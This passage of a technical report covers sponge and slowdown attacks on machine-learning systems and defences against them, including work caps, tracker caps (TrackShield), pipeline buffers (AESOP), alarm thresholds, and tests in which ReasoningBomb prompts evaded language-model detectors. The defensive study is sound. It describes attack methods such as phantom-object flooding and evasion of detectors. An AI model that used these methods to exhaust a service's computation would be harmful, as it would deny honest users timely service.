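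Heat can also distort the results. Processors slow themselves down when hot, a safeguard called thermal throttling, so whatever the tester runs last tends to look slow. Shumailov and colleagues ran about 30,000 inputs to let the temperature settle before they began measuring. After that, 100 observations of each kind were enough to detect a 1.5% difference in energy on an ordinary processor. When the temperature was unstable, they needed about three times as many. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other and doesn't assume a bell curve. On a graphics processor, the readings varied by more than 15%, and they could not detect a difference that small. Measuring an attack that multiplies the work by 20 takes much less care, but throttling may still matter in production, because a long attack could heat the machine and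 slow the ordinary requests that follow.

A cache can hide the effect of a sponge input because it stores earlier results so that the system needn't compute them again. In the attack on Microsoft's translator, slow inputs became fast when the team sent them again, and the team suspected a cache. To measure how much computation the model needs, the tester should turn the cache off or send a slightly different input each time. A second run with the cache on then shows what users would experience.

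Testers can also easily make the mistake of choosing the comparison after seeing the results. Suppose a sponge prompt produces 4,000 tokens and the tester compares it with ordinary prompts that also produced long answers. The factor will be close to 1, because the tester has selected the baseline by output length, which is what the attack increases. Gu and colleagues advise matching inputs on things the attack cannot change, such as the type of task. If the attack alters an existing input, the unaltered version is the right comparison. They also warn against treating repeated timings as separate attacks. A thousand timings of one sponge input show how noisy the measurement is, but not how other sponge inputs behave.

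### The worst input found and the worst possible

A search can show that a system is vulnerable, but it cannot show that a system is safe. The costliest input found is only a minimum for the true worst case. Manu and colleagues, for instance, restricted their searches to short English-like strings and acknowledge that this may have missed effective attacks. A mathematical bound works from the other side, by proving that no input can cost more than a certain amount:

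$$\text{worst input found} \leq \text{true worst case} \leq \text{proven bound}$$

Interval bound propagation is one way to calculate such a bound. It calculates the range of values each neuron in the first layer could produce from the range each pixel can take, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on. If a neuron's range contains only zero, no image can activate it. The upper bound on the share of non-zero values is the share of neurons not proven to be always zero.

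The bound may be much too high because the method doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron outputs x and another outputs 1 − x. A third neuron adds the two, subtracts 1.5 and replaces a negative result with zero. Since the first two always add up to 1, the third always outputs zero. But the method uses only the separate ranges of the first two, each 0 to 1, so its upper bound for the third is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bound can be quite weak for general networks. They used it to prove that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer, and trained their networks in a way that made the bound tight.

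Shumailov and colleagues calculated this bound for their image classifiers. On DenseNet-121, gradient search made 82.6% of values non-zero and the proven maximum was 82.9%, so a better search could have added at most 0.3 percentage points. On ResNet-50, the search reached 88.5% and the bound was 99.8%. The search may have missed much worse images, or the bound may be loose, and we cannot tell which from these numbers alone.

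Simple arithmetic can sometimes give a more useful limit on how much energy an attack can add. On a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros, ResNet-50 used 84.2% as much energy on ordinary photographs as it would have without skipping any. An attacker can at most eliminate this saving, which would raise energy use by about 19% (1/0.842 ≈ 1.19). Across the seven classifiers tested, the maximum increase ranges from 15% to 41%. If the battery can supply that much extra energy, the defender doesn't need to search for the worst image.

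Proving a bound on time is much harder, because the proof has to cover the hardware as well. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor designed to make such a proof possible. Its local memory always responds within one clock cycle, and its schedule is fixed before the program runs. Only main memory has variable timing, so the calculation assumes its worst delay. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives a complete example for the controller of a small autonomous race car, which has to produce a command every 100 ms. On a processor built for predictable timing, the analysis guaranteed that the controller would finish within 82.83 ms if it used fixed-point arithmetic, a simpler way to represent fractions. The analysis could not guarantee the 100 ms deadline with ordinary floating-point numbers.

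Most systems run on graphics processors, where caches, changing clock speeds and competing programs make such a proof very difficult. The practical compromise is to limit the amount of work and measure the time taken at that limit. If the software stops every answer at 600 tokens, no prompt can produce more. The time for 600 tokens is still only a measurement, so it needs a safety margin.

### An example test report

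The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a question-answering service that can generate ten answers at once and aims to finish each one within 20 seconds. The service receives 1.2 requests per second. The median ordinary answer is 200 tokens long and takes 4 seconds to generate, but the average time is 5 seconds because some answers are long. The output limit is 4,000 tokens.

The tester fixes a set of 500 ordinary questions in advance and then searches for questions that take more computation to answer. Answers to the 20 most demanding reach 4,000 tokens in all five runs and take 80 seconds each, so the amplification factor is 20 in both tokens and time. The time to read the question barely changes, so the extra time comes from generating the answer. In the mixed test, sponge inputs replace one request in ten for ten minutes. The tester then lowers the output limit to 600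 tokens and repeats the test.

| Measure | Ordinary traffic | 10% sponge inputs, limit of 4,000 | 10% sponge inputs, limit of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answer, in tokens | 1,100 | 4,000 | 600 |
| Honest users' p50 | 4 s | 154 s | 4 s |
| Honest users' p95 | 11 s | 290 s | 11 s |
| Honest users' p99 | 15 s | 304 s | 14 s |
| Honest answers later than 20 s | 0.2% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Time to clear the queue afterwards | Not applicable | 12.5 minutes | Under 1 minute |
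| Honest answers cut short | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The collapse in the middle column occurs because one sponge input in ten raises the average time per answer to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5 seconds. Working on ten answers at once, the system finishes 0.8 requests per second while 1.2 arrive, so the queue grows by 0.4 requests per second and reaches 240 after ten minutes. The queue starts to grow when sponge inputs exceed about 4.4% of requests, or roughly three a minute, which is too few to trigger most rate limiters.

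The lower limit reduces the highest possible factor in output tokens from 20 to 3, including for prompts the tester never tried. It also cuts off 3% of answers to legitimate users, so the company must decide whether to accept this or give those users a separate, slower service. The report should record the model version, settings, hardware and arrival pattern, as well as what the tester left out, in this case any text the service retrieves from the web.

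## Limiting the work one input can cause

In the example above, a lower output limit protected the service even against prompts the tester never tried. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a general version of this defence in their 2021 sponge study. Before releasing a model, the operator measures how much time or energy it uses on ordinary inputs and chooses a cut-off. The system then stops work on any input that reaches the cut-off and returns an error.

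They expected this to be enough in many cases where the attacker wants to drain a battery. Take the earlier sensor, which runs for 24 hours on one charge and spends 30% of its energy on the model. If every input were an attack that used 28 times the average energy, the battery would last about 2.6 hours. With a cut-off at 5 times the average, it would last about 11 hours. The attacker can still do some damage by sending inputs that reach the cut-off.

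An error message is less useful in a self-driving car, which must still detect what is on the road. For such systems, Shumailov and colleagues recommended designing for the worst case and adding a fallback if necessary, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane while alerting the driver.

### Why a limit works on unfamiliar attacks

A filter has to classify each input as an attack or not, and an attacker can keep changing an input until the filter lets it through. A limit requires no classification, and Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that an attacker's effort can raise a filter's error rate but has no effect on a limit. A limit disadvantages honest users whose inputs exceed it, and the operator controls how many users are affected by choosing the limit's value.

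Even a filter that catches most attacks may not help much if each one it misses causes a lot of computation. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on 900 ordinary and 90 attack images and placed it in front of a traffic-monitoring pipeline. When 10 of 100 images were attacks, the filter caught 8. The two it missed increased number-plate readings from 64 to about 1,950 and cut the pipeline's image-processing rate to about a quarter of normal.

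### Choosing the value

Suppose legitimate requests take a median of 40 ms, with 99% finishing within 120 ms and 99.9% within 200 ms. A 200 ms limit caps every request at 5 times the median and cuts off about 1,000 legitimate requests in a million. A 120 ms limit lowers the cap to 3 times the median but cuts off about 10,000.

Amazon's engineers choose time-outs between services in the same way, according to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library. They decide what share of healthy requests they are willing to cut off, such as 0.1%, and set the time-out at the matching percentile of measured response times, in this case the 99.9th. This takes many measurements, because in a sample of 1,000 requests only one lies above that percentile, and a single odd request could determine the limit. A sample of 100,000 has about 100 requests above it.

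The operator should also compare the limit with the deadline. If an answer is due within 100 ms, a limit of 200 ms still allows late answers. The operator could lower the limit to 100 ms after checking how many honest requests take longer than that. If too many do, no limit can both enforce the deadline and let enough honest requests finish, so the system has to become faster.

A refusal rate of 0.1% can hide a much higher rate for some users. If 1% of requests contain long documents and all the refusals fall on them, one in ten of those requests will fail. Operators can detect this by counting refusals separately for each kind of request, and might give long documents a higher limit and their own queue.

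The Amazon guide describes several mistakes that also apply here:

- If the 99.9th percentile is close to the median, a small slowdown can cause mass refusals. With a median of 40 ms and a limit of 44 ms, an extra 5 ms per request would make the system refuse more than half of them. The guide recommends adding some padding.
- The timer may include work the operator forgot about. One Amazon system had a time-out of about 20 ms that also covered setting up a secure connection, so some requests failed whenever a new server started.
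- Software that automatically retries failed requests multiplies the load. If each of five layers tries three times, one request can become 243 at the bottom layer. A client that sends a refused sponge input three times turns a limit of 200 ms into 600 ms of work, so the error should tell the client not to retry.

Limiting the number of items processed, such as bounding boxes or tokens, avoids some of the problems of a time limit. Speed can vary so much between similar servers that a limit in milliseconds that suits one may cause another to refuse many legitimate requests. Both servers can use the same limit on items, though the operator still has to measure how long that much work takes.

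### Where to put the limit

Suppose an attack makes an object detector produce 10,000 candidate boxes. If NMS compares every pair, it makes about 50 million comparisons. An admission cap of 1,000 passes only the 1,000 boxes with the highest confidence scores to NMS, which then makes at most about 500,000 comparisons. The software still has to sort all 10,000 boxes, but sorting takes far less work than comparing every pair.

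An emission cap of 10, like the one in the EVADE study, would not by itself reduce the 50 million comparisons. Gu and colleagues note that it could if the software stopped early. NMS works down from the most confident box, so it could stop once it had kept 10 boxes, after at most about 100,000 comparisons. The widely used version in the torchvision library doesn't stop early. Language models are an exception, because a limit on output tokens also limits the work of generating them.

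An admission cap can also be too high to have any effect. The Ultralytics software that runs many YOLO detectors caps the number of boxes entering NMS at 30,000, but YOLOv5 never passes on more than 25,000. The operator should run a stress test to check that the cap takes effect.

A time-out stops work after a set time, whatever caused the delay. This makes it a useful last resort for stages where the amount of work can't be counted in advance. But it can also stop legitimate work that is slow because a chip has overheated or another program is using the processor, and the results may be missing or incomplete. Ultralytics, for example, processes images in batches and abandons the remaining images if non-maximum suppression exceeds its time limit, so one attack image could deprive other users of their results. The time-out also has to stop the computation itself, because the server may keep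 working if only the client stops waiting.

Constant-time execution makes the system do the same amount of work for every input. This prevents attackers from adding work and observers from learning about an input by timing the response. The drawback is that easy inputs take as long as hard ones. Gu and colleagues cite a proposal for constant-time NMS, but the code released with it implements only the timing attack. Some newer detectors have nearly constant running times because they have no NMS step and always evaluate a fixed number of possible objects. In *TrackFlood*, their running time stayed within 1% of normal under attack, but the extra boxes slowed down the tracker.

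### Caps inside a tracker

SlowTrack fills a tracker's list with phantom objects over many frames, so limiting the number of boxes per frame doesn't stop it. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts admission caps inside the tracker.

ByteTrack, the tracker used with TrackShield, matches the detector's boxes to the objects on its list in three rounds per frame. It starts with the boxes the detector is most confident about, then tries less certain boxes on objects that are still unmatched, and finally handles objects it has only just begun to follow. An attacker could flood any of these rounds, so TrackShield limits both the number of objects and the number of boxes in each round.

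To set the caps, the team ran ordinary video through the tracker, recorded the number of objects and boxes in each round, took the 99th percentile and added a margin of 1%. For one street video, this gave caps of 24 objects and 20 boxes in the first round, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore considers at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs per frame, however many phantoms the attacker creates. Without the caps, a list of 1,678 objects and 500 boxes could produce more than 800,000 pairs.

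If there are too many candidates, TrackShield selects the most confident boxes and the objects with the longest record of matches. It discards the other boxes for that frame but leaves the other objects on the list, because some of them may be real.

The full policy is also meant to keep the list short. A monitor compares the tracker's counts with their normal values. When a frame looks abnormal, TrackShield accepts at most 15 new objects. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes objects that meet two of three conditions: being very new, having few matches, and having low detector confidence.

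The team tested each part on a Jetson AGX Orin, the same small computer as in the SlowTrack measurements above.

| Condition | Average objects on the list | Average tracking time | p99 for the whole pipeline | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, new-object limit and deletion only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
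| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full policy | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone made tracking 11 times faster, but about four frames in five still missed the 50 ms deadline. Most of the objects the caps excluded never expired in this version of the tracker, so the list kept growing and the software still had to update every entry. Deleting suspicious objects removed most of the remaining delay. The team chose this fairly lenient deadline because the pipeline already exceeded the more common 33 ms without an attack.

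TrackShield adds about 1 ms per frame, which is little for the whole pipeline but raises normal tracking time by a third, from 3.27 to 4.35 ms. It also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the monitor is. MOTA, a standard tracking score, is 100% minus the missed objects, false objects and confused identities as a percentage of the real objects. On ordinary video, TrackShield lowered MOTA from 57.57% to 56.51% at the default setting. At the most sensitive setting, MOTA fell to 17.43% because the monitor flagged almost every frame as abnormal and TrackShield deleted every new object.

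In the accuracy test, at least one of the six caps removed something on 11.2% of ordinary frames, although a cap at the 99th percentile might be expected to affect only 1%. An operator who sets several caps should therefore measure their combined effect.

With TrackShield, the tracker's output under attack was on time but almost empty. Without it, the tracker reported 189,508 false objects over 400 frames and missed 8,263 of the 12,075 real ones. With it, the tracker reported only 36 false objects but missed 12,047 real ones. These figures count each object once for every frame it appeared in. Driving as if the road were empty could be very dangerous. The team argues that on-time output, even if poor, gives other parts of the system a chance to switch to a fallback. For that to work, the tracker has to signal that its output is unreliable.

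On six of seven videos, the full policy made tracking 23 to 27 times faster under attack. On the seventh, the attack barely worked, raising the average list length from 41.5 to 50.2 objects, but TrackShield still cut the list to 4, which probably did more harm than the attack.

The team also tried the caps on BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that runs a neural network on every box to describe what the object looks like. This step, called re-identification, helps the tracker recognise an object that has been out of sight. The attack raised tracking time from about 0.1 to 26.65 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced it only to 10.94 seconds. Re-identification took 10.85 seconds of that because it processed all the boxes before the caps were applied. These times come from a single run under each condition.

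The caps would still limit an adaptive attacker to 564 pairs, but the attacker could concentrate on steps the caps don't limit, such as re-identification, predicting each object's next position and maintaining the list. The team tested only attack images made for an undefended tracker, so it is unknown how much delay this could cause.

### Caps in front of the tracker

Capping the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker would also protect re-identification. *TrackFlood* tests two versions of this cap with ByteTrack. One keeps at most K boxes from the whole image. The other divides the image into a grid and keeps at most three boxes per region, which is meant to stop an attacker from spreading phantom boxes across the scene.

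| Detector and cap | Boxes kept on ordinary video | Slowdown of the whole pipeline under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, no cap | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR, K = 40 | 97% | 1.07 times |
| RT-DETR, K = 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR, K = 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| RT-DETR, three per region | 33% | 1.04 times |
| YOLO26, no cap | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26, K = 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26, K = 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |
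| YOLO26, three per region | 88% | 1.09 times |

With RT-DETR, the strictest overall cap was a bad trade because it discarded 58% of ordinary detections to remove an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. The grid did worse on both measures. A cap of 40 looks useless in this table only because the attack produced about 37 boxes per frame. RT-DETR can output up to 300 boxes, and a stronger attack could get much closer to that number. A cap of 40 would then prevent most of the extra work while discarding only 3% of ordinary detections. The team tested the caps only against the modest attack, so this benefit is calculated, not measured.

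The percentages count all boxes equally, although losing a pedestrian ahead is worse than losing a distant parked car. An attacker who knows about the cap could also give the phantoms higher confidence than the real objects, so that they fill every place. The tracker would then stay fast but follow no real objects. The list can also still grow over time, and with 10 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, it could reach about 300 objects.

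### When limits don't add up

Even if each stage stays within its own time limit, the delays can add up and make the whole system miss its deadline. The operator can set stage limits that total less than the deadline, or give each input one total time limit that all stages share.

When one model passes its outputs to another, the limits on each can multiply. If a detector passes on at most 100 vehicles per image and reading each number plate takes at most 200 ms, one image can still occupy the plate reader for 20 seconds.

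AESOP exploits this kind of multiplication. Li and colleagues built a pipeline to resemble a real deployment, with a detector that sends people to face recognition and vehicles to a plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much arithmetic as recognising a face, so the attack fills the image with phantom vehicles. The team then added three common measures. They raised the confidence required to count a detection, processed items in batches of 16, and limited the buffers between stages so that new items were dropped when a buffer was full.

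| Set-up | Images per second | Plates processed | Items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and limited buffers | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 (96.7%) |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 (96.4%) |

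Without limited buffers, the pipeline ran at no more than about 3% of its normal speed. The higher threshold helped little because the attack produces phantoms with high confidence, and batching made each reading faster without reducing their number. Limited buffers restored more than half of the normal speed by dropping almost everything, so an operator who watched only images per second might think the system had largely recovered.

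Li and colleagues conclude that a traffic monitor in this state would fail to record about 96% of passing vehicles, though they didn't measure this directly. Every image in these runs was an attack image, so most of the dropped items must have been phantoms. But the buffer can't distinguish phantoms from real vehicles, so if the two arrive mixed together, it will probably drop both at a similar rate.

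A cap on each image might avoid much of this loss. When 10 of 100 images were attacks, the undefended pipeline processed about 9,300 plates, compared with 64 for 100 ordinary images. If each image could send at most 20 vehicles to the plate reader, the attack images would account for no more than 200. Real vehicles in those images might still go unrecorded, but vehicles in the other 90 images would no longer share the buffer with thousands of phantoms. Li and colleagues also suggest limiting the work on each path through the pipeline according to its usual share of traffic, so that an attack can be detected when it exceeds the limit. They haven't tested this, and if all images share the same limit, phantoms could still use up the capacity that real vehicles need.

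## Setting alarm thresholds on live performance

A cap limits the damage an attack can do, but the operator also needs an alarm to know that an attack is under way. With TrackShield, the tracker stayed on time under attack while missing nearly every real object, so someone watching only the response time would have noticed little. To set up an alarm, the operator picks a signal to watch, learns its range in ordinary use, chooses a threshold and decides what happens when live traffic crosses it.

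### Choosing a signal

A slowdown often leaves a model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. In their survey, Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor of answer quality may miss such an attack unless it also tracks something like timing, repetition or cut-off answers. Timing can also fail as a signal, since the attack on spiking networks by Raptis and Stratigopoulos aims to keep decisions about as fast as usual, which leaves energy or the count of pulses as the only useful signal.

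| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Anything that makes users wait, including queues | Also rises with heat, network delays and honest load |
| Energy | Battery drain at normal speed | Noisy, and hard to measure for a single request |
| Activation density (the share of non-zero activations) | Inputs that stop a chip from skipping zeros | Attacks overlap with ordinary inputs |
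| Internal counts, such as candidate boxes or layers run | Extra work, at the stage where it starts | Misses any stage the operator didn't think to count |
| Output length | Runaway text generation | Hard honest questions also get long answers |
| Error rate on labelled samples | Accuracy poisoning | Labels arrive late, and small changes need many samples |
| Fixed probe requests | Changes in the system itself | Reveal nothing about what other users send |

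Gu and colleagues used only counts and ratios in TrackShield's monitor, because an alarm based on time would need a new threshold for each device and would go off whenever the hardware slowed down.

Two of their six signals help to tell a crowded street from an attack: the share of tracked objects that match a box in the new frame, and the share of boxes that match a tracked object. Real objects usually keep matching from frame to frame, while phantoms match less often. The median shares were 70% of objects and 55% of boxes on ordinary video, and 52% and 25% under attack, though the team measured the two conditions with different parts of the defence switched on.

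For language model services, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests tracking the size, token use and cost of each request, the time spent splitting text into tokens, and the rate of errors such as "too many requests".

The error rate is still the right signal for accuracy poisoning, but measuring it precisely takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose a spam filter normally gets 5% of messages wrong and staff check 200 messages a day. They expect 10 errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 20 errors, so it would usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%. If staff checked 2,000 messages a day, the alarm would go off at 130 errors, or 6.5%, and would probably catch the same rise.

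### Telling heavy load from hostile input

A rise in response time may come from ordinary high demand rather than an attack. The operator can send the same probe request every minute, with caching and any randomness in the model turned off, and record how long it takes and how much computation it uses. Comparing these measurements with those from live traffic narrows down the cause.

| Probe's time | Probe's work | Work per live request | Likely cause |
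|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Normal | Normal | Heavy honest load, slow hardware or a flood of simple requests |
| Normal or longer | Normal | Higher | Sponge inputs, or a new kind of honest use |
| Normal or longer | Higher | Normal or higher | A change to the model, its settings or its software, possibly through tampering |

A person still has to look at the requests behind the pattern in the second row, because a thousand students uploading their theses in the same week would produce the same pattern. A probe can't detect a hidden trigger unless it happens to contain that trigger.

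### Learning the normal range

A common way to score a new value is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. A single extreme value in the history can distort both, so a robust score uses medians instead:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here x is the new value and MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the past values from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve.

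Suppose a detector produced 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 160 candidate boxes in nine recent frames, with the 160 caused by a group of people walking past. The median is 101. The distances from it are 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 59, and their median is 2, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 2 = 2.97. A new frame with 113 boxes scores 12 / 2.97 = 4.0, which is suspicious. With the ordinary average of 107 and standard deviation of 20, it would score only 0.3, because the one crowded frame raises both.

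If a signal hardly varies, the MAD can be zero, which makes the score infinite. TrackShield avoids this by adding 5% of the median to the denominator and setting a minimum for it. In the example, that would raise the denominator from 2.97 to 8.0 and lower the score for 113 boxes to 1.5, so it also makes the alarm less sensitive.

Normal levels also drift, as when a street fills up towards rush hour. A moving average follows such changes by moving a small step towards each new value:

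$$m_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,m_{\text{old}} + \alpha x$$

With α = 0.1 and a starting average of 101, frames with 104, 106 and 108 boxes move the average to 101.3, 101.8 and 102.4. If the moving average replaces the median in the score, the frame with 108 boxes scores 2.1 instead of 2.4. A sudden jump to 120 in the next frame still scores 5.9. TrackShield uses α = 0.02, so after a lasting change in the box count, the average moves halfway to the new level in 34 frames, or about a second of video at 30 frames per second.

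An attack could raise the moving average until a flood of boxes counts as normal. TrackShield therefore updates its baseline only from frames that score below the alarm threshold and in which no admission cap removed anything. However, the baseline may then never adjust to a large legitimate change. If someone moves the camera to a much busier street, the alarm may keep going off until the operator remeasures the baseline.

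### Setting the threshold

Response times and answer lengths have far more extreme values than a bell curve does, so the operator shouldn't rely on the bell-curve estimate that only about 1 score in 740 will exceed 3. It is safer to replay several weeks of ordinary traffic, including the busiest days, and count the alarms at each candidate threshold. Replaying inputs from a stress test then shows how many attacks each threshold would catch.

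TrackShield adds up the scores of its six signals and compares the total with a threshold. The team tried four thresholds on the same video, with and without an attack.

| Threshold | Ordinary frames that triggered a response | Attacked frames that triggered a response | Tracking score (MOTA) on ordinary video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 17.43% |
| 6 (default) | 5.2% | 94.8% | 56.51% |
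| 8 | 0.5% | 91.8% | 56.75% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 91.2% | 56.75% |

Without the defence, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) on ordinary video was 57.57%. Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 removed nine in ten of the defence's responses on ordinary frames, while the response rate on attacked frames fell by only 3 percentage points. The attack was very large, though, and the higher thresholds would probably be the first to miss a subtler one.

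The collapse at a threshold of 4 probably involves feedback. After repeated alarms, TrackShield deletes every newly tracked object. Each deleted object's box then matches nothing in the next frame, which raises the count of unmatched boxes and helps keep the alarm on. When the team stopped deleting objects in their first frame and relaxed one of the conditions for deletion, MOTA at the same threshold rose to 56.99%, so most of the damage had come from a poor response to the alarm.

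Requiring several alarms before acting also helps. TrackShield starts deletion when three frames in five are suspicious. If each ordinary frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this would happen by chance in about one in 100,000 five-frame windows. The true rate is higher because real frames aren't independent, as when a crowd stays in view for many frames.

### When attacks are rare

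Suppose a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 legitimate request in 10,500.

Detectors in other areas of computer security have had the same problem with false alarms. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) reviews methods for spotting programs that steal secrets by observing a processor's cache. Of the 39 papers that measured accuracy, 32 reported false alarms, and the review points out that even a very small rate adds up when a detector runs for a long time on many programs. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) tested a detector for similar attacks on Cloudflare's servers, which run scripts for many customers.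 The lowest threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 21.41%. Multiplying the threshold by 4 cut the rate to 0.61%, by 8 to 0.26%, and by 64 to zero. The team assumed that nobody was attacking the live system, so this test couldn't measure how many attacks each threshold would miss.

False alarms are less of a problem for detecting slowdowns than they first appear, because an attack that overloads a service can't be very rare. In the question-answering service from the example test report, the queue started to grow when sponge inputs exceeded about 4.4% of requests. At that share, a million requests contain 44,000 attacks, and the same detector raises 41,800 true alarms and 9,560 false ones, so about four in five alarms are real. A few sponge inputs a day are still hard to find among the false alarms, but they do much less harm.

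Grouping alarms by account can help detect rarer attacks. If one account sends all 100 attacks, the detector flags about 95 of its requests, while an honest account that sends 100 requests gets about one flag. An attacker can avoid this by sending each attack from a different account. Honest users whose requests always need a lot of computation may also collect many flags, so this method is likely to single out the same people repeatedly.

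### What an alarm should trigger

The right response to an alarm depends largely on how it would affect honest users if the alarm were false. The choices compare as follows in the example with 100 attacks in a million requests.

| Response | Cost of the alarms |
|---|---|
| Log the request | A little storage |
| Move it to a slower queue | 9,999 honest requests wait longer |
| Refuse it | 9,999 honest requests fail |
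| Send it to a person | About 168 hours of work, at one minute per alarm |

The threshold for logging a request can be low. The threshold for moving it to a slower queue can be higher, and refusing it can require a still higher threshold or repeated alarms from one account. People should review related alarms together, such as all those from one customer or one retrieved web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends alarms on unusual bills, separate queues, and circuit breakers, which temporarily stop sending work to a failing part of the system. A circuit breaker that shuts off everyone's access would cause the outage the attacker wanted, so it should act on the smallest group of users or tools that contains the problem.

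The log needs enough detail to trace an attack to its source. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, advises recording a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, intermediate steps and tool use. The survey of language model vulnerabilities adds the model version and which documents were retrieved. Without these, an operator could see that answers had become longer but not which web page or update was responsible. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, suggests defining suspicious patterns separately for each risk and including signals from other controls, such as rate limits. A sudden tenfold rise in how often a cap takes effect is a useful alarm in itself.

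### Evidence on activation density

In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe monitoring activation density as a lightweight way to notice sponge inputs, citing Müller and Quiring's study of uniform images. That study measured densities but didn't build or test a detector. On all seven classifiers, its sponge inputs produced denser activations on average than ordinary photographs did. But the 100 densest of 50,000 ordinary photographs averaged 68% non-zero activations on ResNet-18, slightly more than the sponge inputs from the genetic search. A threshold low enough to catch those sponge inputs would also flag ordinary photographs of plain skies or underwater scenes.

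Brachemi Meftah and colleagues published the full range of densities for two classifiers on two datasets, so readers can see what a threshold would do.

| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary images | Genetic search | Uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.537–0.641 | 0.623–0.624 | 0.643–0.644 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.532–0.656 | 0.641–0.642 | 0.675 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.617–0.679 | 0.655–0.657 | 0.639–0.640 |
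| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.595–0.655 | 0.645–0.646 | 0.656 |

A threshold set just above the densest ordinary image would miss every sponge input from the genetic search. It would catch the uniform images in three of the four cases, but in two of those the margin is only 0.001 to 0.003, so a different set of ordinary images could easily contain one that crosses the threshold.

These misses would do little harm, because the attacks hardly worked. The uniform images raised estimated energy use by at most about 3%, and on MobileNet-V2 with CIFAR-10 they lowered it. Density monitoring may be more useful on a chip that gains more from skipping zeros, or when averaged over thousands of inputs, where a small but lasting rise would stand out. Neither study tested these possibilities.

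### Detectors for language models

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors against ReasoningBomb, their attack on reasoning models with short, natural-looking prompts. The input detector combined a filter for improbable wording with the language model GPT-4o, which judged whether a prompt was designed to cause excessive reasoning. The output detector had GPT-4o judge only the first 2,000 tokens of the response, because by the end the computation would already have been spent. The joint detector raised an alarm if either of the others did. ReasoningBomb evaded the input detector 99.8% of the time, the output detector 98.7% and the joint detector 98.4%.

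All of these tests used one target model, Qwen3-32B. The results for other prompts help to explain what the detectors were picking up.

| Prompts | Average tokens in the response | Flagged by the joint detector |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,394 | 0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 12,662 | 1.1% |
| Engorgio attack | 199 | 100% |
| AutoDoS attack | 5,477 | 100% |
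| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 1.6% |

The detectors caught every Engorgio prompt. These prompts are gibberish, and they produced shorter responses than legitimate factual questions. The detectors flagged ReasoningBomb prompts about as rarely as legitimate mathematics problems. In effect, they detected strange text and had almost no ability to recognise prompts that use a lot of computation.

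None of the three detectors counted tokens. An alarm at 10,000 tokens would probably have caught most ReasoningBomb responses, but it would also have flagged many of the mathematics problems. In their survey, Gu and colleagues doubt these particular detectors because of the results, but leave open whether later ones could do better. *ATLAS* recommends checking inputs for signs of attack before the model runs, and the July 2026 version lists excessive computation among the possible effects of such inputs. Given the ReasoningBomb results, this check probably shouldn't be the only protection.

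Detectors can also monitor the model's internal state. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) presents an attack that traps vision-language models in endless loops and shrinks their internal activations. It tested an alarm that triggers when the size of these activations falls below a threshold, using 50 clean images and 50 attack images. With the threshold two standard deviations below the clean average, the alarm caught 56% of attacks and wrongly flagged 12% of clean images. With the threshold at the average, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 58%. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, the lower threshold would raise about 120,000 false alarms and 56 true ones.

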